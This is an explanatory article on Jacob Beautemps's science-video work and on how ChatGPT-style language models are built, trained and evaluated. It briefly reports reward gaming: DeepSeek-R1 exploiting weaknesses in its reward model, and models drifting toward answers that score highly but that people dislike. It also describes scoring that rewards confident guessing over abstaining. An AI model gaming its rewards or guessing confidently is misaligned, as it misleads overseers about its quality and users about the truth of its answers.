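# Jacob Beautemps's Breaking Lab explainers on ChatGPT and large language models

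## Who Jacob Beautemps is and how he makes explainer videos

Jacob Beautemps is a German science communicator who presents Breaking Lab, a German-language YouTube channel about science and technology. The channel regularly covers energy and transport, including solar power, heat pumps, hydrogen aircraft and nuclear fusion. By May 2023 it had also published an explainer on how ChatGPT works, for people who had heard a lot about the chatbot but little about the technology behind it.

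ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content after learning from examples. ChatGPT writes using a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program made up of very many simple, connected calculations. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is the process that sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

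Beautemps had planned to become a teacher. He grew up in Essen, studied physics and social sciences at the University of Cologne, and worked on the side at i&u TV, the production company of the television host Günther Jauch. The company asked him to set up a YouTube channel, and he worked behind the camera until the presenter cancelled and he had to step in, as he told Krauß in *There can be no science without freedom* (2024). Breaking Lab started in 2018, and he still makes it with i&u TV. It passed 500,000 subscribers in June 2022 and had nearly 720,000 at the end of 2025, according to GDNÄ's interview *It's wonderful to inspire others*, where he says it averages 4.5 million views a month. He also has an English-language channel, The German Science Guy.

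The Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians (GDNÄ) chose Beautemps for its 2025 Lorenz Oken Medal, a science communication prize it awards every two years. In GDNÄ's *Award for outstanding science communication*, the selection committee praises him for presenting complex topics in an understandable and innovative way and for reaching young people. The committee does not mention accuracy, which matters most in an explainer on a technical subject.

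### His working method

What is known about how the videos are made comes from Beautemps himself, mostly from the GDNÄ interview. He publishes two new videos a week with an editorial team of five, himself included. He says he works from studies and other reputable sources and cites them as in a scientific paper. If a mistake gets through, he corrects it in one of the next videos, which he thinks builds trust. He refers hostile commenters to the sources instead of arguing with them. He also says he has made no major mistakes in eight years, a claim that nobody outside the channel seems to have checked.

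Two videos a week is a fast schedule. Even if all five people worked full time on these videos alone, each video would get about twelve working days of labour in total, and Beautemps also has television work, talks and a second channel. That is probably enough time to read a few studies carefully, but hardly enough for a specialist to review every script. Corrections made in a later video reach the regular audience, but someone who finds the old video through a search may never learn that it contained an error. This matters more for a video from ChatGPT's first months than for one about heat pumps, whose working principle will not change.

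Beautemps looks for subjects that people discuss widely but hardly anyone examines in depth. He gives the heat pump as an example. During the German debate about heat pumps, he says, most people did not know how they worked, so he spent almost 20 minutes explaining the principle, and more than 1.2 million people watched.

Beautemps has firm ideas about how to explain things, which he says come from research. He thinks presenters should use questions and, in particular, bring up the misconceptions viewers already hold. They should also introduce themselves and their expertise, and say where their information comes from. He says pictures and emotion help people remember.

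Beautemps followed this recipe in a short video on Newton's laws of motion that he made for one of his studies. It opens with interviews in which people predict which of two balls, one heavy and one light, will hit the ground first. Most pick the heavy one. The video then shows the balls landing together and explains why. Gravity does pull harder on the heavy ball, but that ball also has proportionally more inertia, or resistance to any change in its motion. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the mass cancels (mg/m = g) and both balls speed up equally. The video illustrates inertia by comparing pushing a real car with pushing a toy one. It starts with the wrong answer because a 2007 study by Muller and colleagues, on which Beautemps relies, found that students learn more from a video that addresses their misconceptions.

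### What his own research found

Beautemps earned his doctorate in physics education at Cologne in 2024. His thesis, *How to Make Educational Videos More Effective*, combines three published studies he wrote with his supervisor, André Bresges.

The first was a survey of more than 5,000 people who regularly watch science videos, asking about their habits and which features of a video matter to them. Beautemps and Bresges drew six elements of a successful video from the answers: structure, reliability, quality, community integration, presenter and topic. They used these to derive 17 rules for people who make such videos. The survey found that viewers want to hear the topic at the start and a summary at the end, with the important points repeated in between. Good sound matters more to them than a good picture, perhaps because so many watch on a phone. Most prefer a length of 7 to 15 minutes.

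"Successful" here means successful according to people who already like science videos. The survey did not measure whether anyone learned anything. Beautemps also reports that viewers place a high value on credible sources, but fewer of them check those sources. Most of the trust that viewers gain from source lists like Breaking Lab's therefore doesn't come from checking them, but the lists are still worth having because critics can use them to test the videos.

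The second study tested whether a parasocial relationship with the presenter helps people learn. In such a relationship, the viewer feels that he knows the presenter, who doesn't know the viewer exists. The term comes from 1956 research on television audiences. The bond grows stronger when viewers spend more time watching and when the presenter seems authentic, which makes YouTube close to ideal for it.

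For *The influence of the parasocial relationship on the learning motivation*, Beautemps and Bresges (2022) recruited participants through science and technology channels and dropped 1,512 who had left the questionnaire incomplete or rushed through it. Of the remaining 2,643, 88 percent were male. Participants answered seven questions on Newton's first and second laws and filled in a questionnaire on motivation. They then watched the four-and-a-half-minute video with the falling balls, presented by Beautemps himself, and answered the same seven questions again. A final questionnaire measured their parasocial relationship with him, with items such as whether the YouTuber seemed like an old friend.

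The average score rose from 3.8 to 4.7 out of 7 after the video. Beautemps and Bresges report an effect size (Cohen's d, the gain divided by a standard deviation) of 0.65, which counts as medium. Dividing by the standard deviation of the gains gives that figure, but the thesis defines the measure using the standard deviation of the first-test scores, which gives about 0.44. There was no comparison group, and some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions a second time.

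The bond with the presenter had almost no correlation with learning gain. The correlation was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was not statistically significant. The bond was weakly correlated with motivation, at 0.19 for interest in the topic and 0.11 for seeing the test as a challenge. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for between 3 and 4 percent of the differences between people. Among the 251 women with usable answers, the two correlations were higher, at 0.25 and 0.21. These correlations don't show which way the influence runs. Liking Beautemps may make physics more interesting, or people who are interested in physics may be quicker to like him.

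Beautemps and Bresges give several reasons for caution about their failure to find a link between the bond and learning. The viewers came from science channels and already knew a lot; 11 percent had full marks before the video began. The study also measured only what people had learned immediately after one short video. Beautemps and Bresges still argue that the bond helps learning, because other research connects motivation with achievement. That is possible, especially over months of watching, but their own data do not show it. The link between the bond and motivation is weak (0.19), so any effect on learning through motivation is likely to be small.

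For the third study, Beautemps, Bresges and Sebastian Becker-Genschow tested 32 trainee physics teachers, whose average age was 23.9, in a laboratory. They made two versions of an animation about why the Earth has seasons. Both had the same sound, but Beautemps stood inside the animation in only one. The trainees took a test before and after watching, and a device below the monitor recorded their gaze 120 times a second.

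People learned from both versions, but they learned more from the one without the presenter, where they also spent more time looking at the parts of the picture that carried the explanation. Beautemps attributes this to cognitive load, since attention is limited and a person on the screen is one more thing to look at. But when the presenter pointed at something with his hands, viewers looked at the relevant area more than they did in the version without him. The study had only 32 participants, all training to teach physics, so the size of these effects is uncertain and a general audience might react differently.

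In the survey, viewers said that the presenter matters a great deal to them, and Beautemps told GDNÄ that he is an important reason why an audience engages with a topic at all. Yet a stronger bond with him was not associated with more learning, and his presence on screen seems to have hindered it. These findings are compatible, because people have to click on a video before they can learn from it. But popularity, trust and enthusiastic comments are poor evidence that an audience has understood something, so understanding has to be tested directly.

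A test can show whether viewers learned what a video taught, but not whether the video was correct. Both experiments used textbook physics, so viewers who absorbed the video learned something true, but a good presenter can teach a mistake just as effectively. None of the three studies used a video about AI, so it remains open whether people who watched Beautemps on ChatGPT understood it and whether what they learned was right. The second question can be answered without testing viewers, by comparing his statements with the technical literature.

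### His videos on AI

For that comparison the material is thin. Two Breaking Lab videos on AI have left a trace in writing.

The ChatGPT explainer is the more important of the two. Schenk (2023), in *ChatGPT*, an article for the German insurer ERGO dated 3 May 2023, recommends the video and quotes from its description in English. Schenk gives no title, length or upload date, but given the article's date, the video must have appeared in ChatGPT's first five months. The description follows the heat pump pattern closely. It begins with the point that there are tips everywhere on making money with ChatGPT, as well as warnings and funny hacks, but that the technology itself tends to get little attention. The next line is a question to the viewer: "Have you really understood how Chat GPT works?" The rest is a promise of a deep dive that will be as understandable as possible and will also cover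 what AI cannot do. Schenk attributes these lines to the channel's creators, so the wording may be the team's and not Beautemps's alone.

The other video is about facial recognition. Its German title translates as "Programming facial recognition with artificial intelligence | State surveillance", and it appears in *Ressourcen für den Unterricht*, TU Dresden's list of classroom materials on AI. The list has two entries under this title, one of 7:32 minutes and one of 14:37, and only the longer one names Breaking Lab. They could be two cuts of the same video, or one could be an error. There is no upload date. Judging by the list's description, the video explains how facial recognition works and how it relates to state surveillance, so it belongs to a different branch of AI from the language models behind ChatGPT.

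A search found no captions, transcripts or later Breaking Lab videos on language models. SPRIND, which funds breakthrough innovations for the German government, interviewed him for its podcast episode *Jacob Beautemps*, but the interview is in German audio and its announced subjects are science YouTube and learning with videos. Krauß's profile mentions AI once, as something that makes disinformation more dangerous, in Krauß's words rather than Beautemps's. Beautemps's own words on generative AI are therefore available in writing only in the translated description of the 2023 explainer and in a few pages near the end of his thesis.

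## How ChatGPT works and is trained, in his account and in the technical literature

With its 2023 explainer, Breaking Lab wanted to cover the technology that other videos about ChatGPT left out and to show how revolutionary the chatbot is. Schenk's article has the subheading "Algorithms, vectors and probabilities", but this doesn't show what Beautemps explained, because the phrase is ERGO's own and the article also recommends an English video by another YouTuber, Arvin Ash.

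His written explanation of the technology takes up three paragraphs of the thesis's closing outlook on the future of learning with media.

### Generative AI in his thesis

Beautemps uses IBM's definition of generative AI as deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) that produce high-quality content based on their training data. His examples are ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL·E, Midjourney and Sora. The definition is sound, but it doesn't explain how these systems generate that content.

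Beautemps writes that a group led by the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow presented generative AI in 2014 under the name "generative adversarial networks". He adds that most AI applications in use rely on supervised learning, in which a network learns from data labelled by hand. Producing good labelled data takes a lot of work, so the initial idea was to use generative AI to synthesise training data. He cites Goodfellow's paper for this.

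The paper describes something more specific. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, for example a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator receives either a real picture or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In mathematical terms, the discriminator tries to maximise the following quantity and the generator tries to minimise it:

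V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is the random input, G(z) is the generated sample, D is the discriminator's probability that its input is real, and E is the average. Training alternates between the two networks. If the generator reproduces the real data perfectly, the best possible discriminator can only guess, and it gives every sample a probability of ½.

The 2014 paper introduced one method of training generative models, not generative AI itself. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss several older approaches in it, including restricted Boltzmann machines, for which they cite work from 1986. Beautemps's remark about supervised learning has some support in the paper, where Goodfellow and colleagues note that deep learning's most striking successes so far had mostly been models that assign a label to an input. But his own source for the remark is a 2012 encyclopedia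 entry, which is old evidence for what was in use in 2024.

The claim about synthetic training data has no basis in the paper. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to avoid probability calculations that had limited generative models. The closest they come to the claim is suggesting, as future work, that features learned by the discriminator could help a classifier when labelled data are scarce. That would reuse part of a trained network without involving artificial examples. Researchers did later use GANs to make extra training data, so Beautemps may have attributed this later use to the original paper.

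A bigger problem is that ChatGPT does not descend from GANs, which belong mainly to the history of image generation. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes them as an initial enabler of text-to-image models, where they achieved the best results for a long time. GANs suit images because the generator learns from small corrections passed back through the discriminator. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Goodfellow and colleagues also list as a disadvantage that a GAN provides no explicit probability for a given sample, whereas language models are designed to compute such probabilities.

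ChatGPT is based on the GPT models, which OpenAI has built since 2018 on the transformer, a network design from 2017. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Beautemps's reference list includes neither the transformer paper nor OpenAI's main paper on training with human feedback. The passage would mislead as a history of ChatGPT, but this shouldn't count too heavily against him, because it is a short outlook in a thesis about video design and none of his results depend on it.

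### From a text to the next token

*Wie funktioniert ChatGPT?* (Hildebrandt, 2023), a set of German slides from the University of Mainz dated 27 February, appeared around the same time as the Breaking Lab video. It centres on the probability of the next word, given all the words before it. Everything else in the system serves to calculate that probability.

The program first splits the text into tokens. Hildebrandt's example is "hamburger", which becomes "ham", "bur" and "ger". Each of the 50,257 possible tokens has a number. The program then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers. Training has set these numbers so that tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. Both figures are from GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Hildebrandt applies them to ChatGPT, whose exact dimensions OpenAI did not publish.

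At this point the word "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank account". The transformer resolves this with a calculation called attention, which mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each vector. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

The model computes three new vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the other token is to the first. Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from becoming too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's new vector is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so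 "bank" can take a lot from "river" and little from "the".

A transformer makes several such calculations in parallel, then passes each vector through a small network, and repeats these steps in each layer. Attention alone does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues add information about each token's position at the start. They built their model for translation, with one half processing the original sentence and the other producing the translation. GPT models use only a version of the second half.

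The transformer's main advantage over older designs was speed. Recurrent networks, the previous standard for text, had to process tokens one after another. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the transformer does not use recurrence, and names GPT among the notable models that followed. During training, a transformer can process all positions in a text at once. Vaswani and colleagues trained their large translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and this parallel processing later made it practical to train on a large part of the internet.

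After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special "stop" token. Always picking the most probable token makes the text repetitive and superficial, according to Hildebrandt, so the program picks at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. The same question can therefore produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

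### Learning from raw text

Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The model receives real text and computes probabilities for the next token at every position. A mask hides later tokens so that the model cannot copy the answer. The error, or loss, at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

If a model is given the first four words of "The Earth orbits the Sun" and assigns "Sun" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. If it assigns "Sun" only 0.1, the loss is 2.303, about 22 times as much. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with more text. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so training on "The Sun orbits the Earth" would raise the probability of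 "Earth" after "The Sun orbits the".

Pretraining is self-supervised because the text itself contains the right answer to every prediction, so nobody has to label it. Hildebrandt calls it "unsupervised", a common but slightly less exact term. Beautemps's contrast between generative AI and training on hand-labelled data therefore holds for this stage. But language models avoided hand-labelling by using text that people had already written, which did not require synthetic data. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books.

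### Learning from human feedback

A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always help the user. Given a question, it might write five more questions, as in an exam paper. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with a three-step method, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to produce InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

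OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and started with around 13,000 prompts, some from its customers and some written by the contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to these prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. This is ordinary supervised learning, so ChatGPT's training includes some of the manual work that Beautemps associates with other kinds of AI.

Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to score each answer. Its loss is again −ln p, but p is now the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-ranked answer in a pair. It depends on the gap between the two scores: p = 1/(1 + e^−gap). With equal scores, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the higher-ranked answer leads by 2 points,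 p rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.127.

For the last step, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human answers. The model wrote the answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version trained on the contractors' examples. Without it, the model can drift towards answers that score highly but that people don't like.

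Raters preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of direct comparisons, although both had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly these contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. More than 96 percent of the data for this stage of training were in English, but InstructGPT could still sometimes follow instructions in other languages.

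### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Any explainer from spring 2023 will be missing a training stage that has since become important, which relies on automatic checks rather than human preferences. Human preferences are unreliable in mathematics, where an elegant answer can be wrong, but a computer can check many mathematical results and can test program code by running it.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this. They started with the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer earned one reward for a correct final result and another for following the required format, which separated the reasoning from the final result but let the reasoning take any form.

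The algorithm scores each answer relative to its group of 16 by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, the rest earn 0, and all have the right format. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so correct answers get a value of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

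After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most frequent of several sampled answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The answers also became much longer. The model increasingly went back over its own steps and tried other approaches, although it was given no examples of this during the reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues point out that the base model could already produce plausible attempts for the reward to select from, because its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code.

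The model from this experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The team therefore trained the finished DeepSeek-R1 in four stages. It first learned to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The third stage was another round of imitation, with about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last was a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models judged these two qualities, and the preference data for the helpfulness model came from DeepSeek-V3 instead of human raters.

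Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because training on them for longer led the model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. They see this as the main limit of the approach, because nobody has a reliable automatic check for tasks such as writing.

### Whether ChatGPT learns from every question

German teaching material from 2023 varied a lot in quality. Medienanstalt NRW's *Wie verlässlich ist ChatGPT?*, lesson material from the online safety initiative klicksafe, tells teachers that ChatGPT draws on an extensive database of texts for its answers, and that it learns from every further input, so its answers become more precise as people ask more questions.

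Both statements are misleading. A language model without a search function has no collection of texts to consult when it answers. What it learned from its training texts is stored in its parameters, which do not change while people use it. A later German checklist, Selbsthilfe RLP's *Das Wichtigste zu ChatGPT auf einen Blick*, correctly says that ChatGPT's settings are fixed after training. A user's question and earlier messages in the same chat influence the answer only because they are part of the text from which the model computes the next token.

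There is some truth in klicksafe's claim. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that customers had typed into a test version, after notifying them that this could happen. So what people type today may help train a future model, but that takes a separate training run, and more questions do not automatically improve the answers.

Beautemps makes neither mistake in his thesis, where he describes generative models as producing content based on their training data. But he doesn't mention tokens, probabilities or human feedback, all of which Hildebrandt covers in 23 slides. Hildebrandt's explanation is weakest on the transformer. He introduces attention, remarks that the architecture is not entirely trivial to explain, and shows a diagram. An animated video could have helped most here.

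### Whether it only predicts the next word

The most common short description of ChatGPT is that it only predicts the next word. There is no evidence that Beautemps has used this description, but anyone explaining the technology has to decide how to address it.

Next-word prediction is a correct description of the model's output, apart from the difference between words and tokens. It also describes pretraining correctly, but fits the later stages of training less well. A reward model scores a complete answer, and the training of DeepSeek-R1 rewards a result that may come after thousands of tokens. After such training, the model's probabilities reflect which answers have earned rewards as well as how a typical text from the internet would continue.

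People often conclude from the description that the model cannot look ahead. The Selbsthilfe RLP checklist, for example, states that ChatGPT does not know how a sentence will end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthened or suppressed them to see how the output changed.

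In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, it ended in "jaguar", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports. Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break.

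This is consistent with training on the next token. One of the researchers gives an example in LessWrong's discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model already needs some representation of the word that follows. Training on next-word prediction therefore rewards some looking ahead.

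In another experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this change, although they found that such a link also operated alongside the two-step route through Texas.

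Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method studies a simplified copy of the model, so the direct interventions on the original are the main evidence. They also tested Claude, not ChatGPT, though both are transformers that learned to predict text. The experiments don't show how often language models plan ahead, but a single clear case is enough to refute the claim that a system trained to predict the next word cannot do so.

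## What language models can and cannot do, and how fast they improve

In the description that Schenk quotes, Breaking Lab promised to show how revolutionary ChatGPT is, and to cover what AI cannot do yet and what it "may never be able to do". The description doesn't name any of these limits, so it contains no prediction that could be checked.

The distinction between "not yet" and "never" is a good one because the two claims need different evidence. Trying a newer model is enough to check whether AI still can't do something, but showing that it never will requires an argument that the method rules the ability out, however much data and computing power developers add. "May never" commits the speaker to very little, and what viewers learn from it depends on the reason given.

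### "Not yet" and "never"

Some limits disappeared so quickly that an explainer from early 2023 could have been out of date the day it went online. Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics of generative AI at the University of Stuttgart, gave an example in Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), a briefing for journalists in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5. About five years earlier, he had started giving language models theory-of-mind tests, which psychologists use to find out whether a person can work out what others think, including their false beliefs. The models failed completely at first. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was the first to do fairly well, although it was still easy to trick. By 2025 he considered the models superhuman at such tests.

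At the same briefing, Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, said he saw no path by which scaling or incremental improvement would ever enable language models to prove that a computer program is correct, secure and efficient. Such proofs require strict rules of inference, he argued, while language models work statistically. He said other AI methods, which specialise in logic, already far surpass good teams of people at this task, and the industry relies on them to make sure that computer hardware works.

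This argument is at least the right sort, since it is about the method, but the inference from "statistical" to "unable to reason logically" is weak. The most probable continuation of a text can be a valid step in a proof. Hagendorff accepted the weaknesses Hoos described but replied that if the trend continued, machine-written code would at some point be clearly better than human code.

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, a month before Hoos spoke, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer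 distinguish between the best models.

Hoos could reply that this took more than scaling, because the models now learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. But DeepSeek had already trained R1 that way before the briefing, so the method was part of the approach he was judging. A narrower version of his claim holds up better. A model that is nearly always right still offers no guarantee, and someone who controls an industrial plant may need one. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a conventional program can provide that guarantee by checking every step. Michael Franke, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, also thought it conceivable at the briefing that combining neural networks with rule-based systems would bring further progress, though he expected no great breakthrough from this within two or three years.

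A year later, in a second briefing, Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt warned against being quick to say that something can't be done. He was discussing whether developers can build explicit rules into neural networks, but his point is general. One working example proves that something is possible, whereas proving it impossible means ruling out every way of doing it.

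### Why language models hallucinate

Hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, matters to anyone who uses ChatGPT to look things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to one cause in pretraining and another in the way developers grade their models. This explanation is more precise than treating hallucination as a permanent limit because a system trained to predict the next token has no separate store of facts to check.

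DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. Birthdays are hard for language models because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues formalize this by comparing two tasks, writing a valid answer and judging whether an answer is valid. Writing is at least as hard, because a model that assigns high probability only to valid answers could also be used to judge validity. They show that, apart from some correction terms, the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in judging. They also derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent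 of birthdays wrong.

That explains why a pretrained model makes errors, but not why it doesn't learn to say "I don't know" in later training. Kalai and colleagues blame the way benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so a model that guesses ranks higher than one that abstains. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, the same guess would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining would score higher.

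Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above t.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Average score of a guess with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 |

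In an article that accompanied the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. o4-mini ranks slightly ahead on correct answers, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would average −0.51 per question and the newer model −0.04.

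The problem persisted in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published a few weeks earlier, reports 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

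These figures measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that knows 90 percent of the answers and guesses on 59 percent of the rest is wrong on 5.9 percent of all questions, about as often as one that knows only half and guesses on 11 percent of the rest, which is wrong on 5.5 percent. The range from 4 to 59 percent among large language models suggests that the rate depends heavily on how companies train them.

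So confident guessing looks like a temporary limit. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a fixed list, and says "I don't know" to every other question, would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use. Training will not remove all ignorance, because some questions have no answer in any data.

### What he expects from AI in education

In the closing outlook of his thesis, Beautemps describes what he hopes language models will do. He starts with a weakness of his own medium, which is that a video can't respond to the person watching it. A video can include a quiz, but responding to each viewer's answer would require a separate clip for each option. With five questions in a row and three possible answers to each, a producer would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 clips.

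His long-term solution is to combine the "text comprehension" of large language models with generated video. Learners can already ask ChatGPT questions or have it test them, he notes, but only in writing, so they miss the benefit of taking in speech and pictures together. A system that understood a learner's answer and generated the next piece of video to match would offer both interaction and that benefit, and he imagines adding virtual reality later. He also expects producers to make videos for particular groups of learners and to have an AI revise their scripts using research on what makes a video effective, including his own rules.

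His evidence for this in 2024 was thin, and he says research was scarce. He cites Leiker and colleagues (2023), who found that people learned as much from an artificial presenter as from a real one. He also cites Chen and Wu (2024), who found that learning poems from generated videos was less mentally demanding than learning them from books with text and photographs. Neither study tested a tutor that responds to the learner. For the value of interaction, he relies on Hake's 1998 research on physics courses, but those students got feedback from teachers and one another. A chatbot may be able to do the same job, but Hake's results can't show that.

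Giving his 17 rules to an AI is also a problem because they describe what viewers like, not what helps them learn. Generated video could help with this by making it cheap to produce many versions of a lesson and test which one teaches best.

The outlook doesn't cover hallucination, which is more serious in tutoring than in most other uses. A pupil learning about the seasons for the first time probably won't notice a wrong answer that a physicist would catch.

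Beautemps asks whether it matters to learners that their teacher is a real person, and whether knowing this affects the parasocial relationship over time. Hagendorff's remarks at the 2025 briefing suggest that such a bond can also form with a machine. He said that people can hardly avoid treating chatbots as human, so they trust them and may carelessly reveal sensitive things about themselves. He expected more emotionally capable systems, spoken conversation and three-dimensional avatars to strengthen the effect, and warned that companies could exploit it. An animated tutor like the one Beautemps describes would have most of these features.

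### Whether "comprehension" is the right word

Beautemps doesn't define "text comprehension", and whether language models have it depends on one's theory of meaning. Franke discussed four such theories at Science Media Center Germany's 2025 briefing.

In the distributional theory, an expression's meaning lies in the contexts where it occurs. Language models have long captured meaning in this sense, and Franke credits them with showing people how much it covers. In the inferential theory, knowing what a sentence means is knowing what follows from it, which presupposes logic. The referential theory ties meaning to the world, so that "snow is white" describes actual snow. Franke thought that models trained on images and video as well as text might get far enough that people would say the models understand what happened in a video, and even why.

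Franke was more doubtful about the fourth theory, which holds that meaning comes from the use of language among people. For example, someone who says he will come to a barbecue has made a commitment, and if he stays away, the host can ask where he was. Franke didn't rule out language use of this kind, but he didn't see it as a direct continuation of current methods, because developers would first need data that adequately represent social interaction.

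For a physics tutor, the inferential theory matters most. If a pupil writes that the heavier ball lands first, the tutor has to recognise the misconception behind the answer and what else the pupil will get wrong because of it. Teachers can test whether a tutor does this.

Franke's main argument against human-like understanding was about chess. Researchers trained a small language model on sequences of moves, and it learned to represent the position on the board and the legal moves. But a human player who sees an invented piece move two or three times can play with it, while such a model would need almost complete retraining. Hagendorff was not convinced, because larger models can learn from a few examples. This reply seems fair, since a user can explain the new piece to ChatGPT in the prompt, which was not possible with the small model. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about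 what ChatGPT would do with the explanation.

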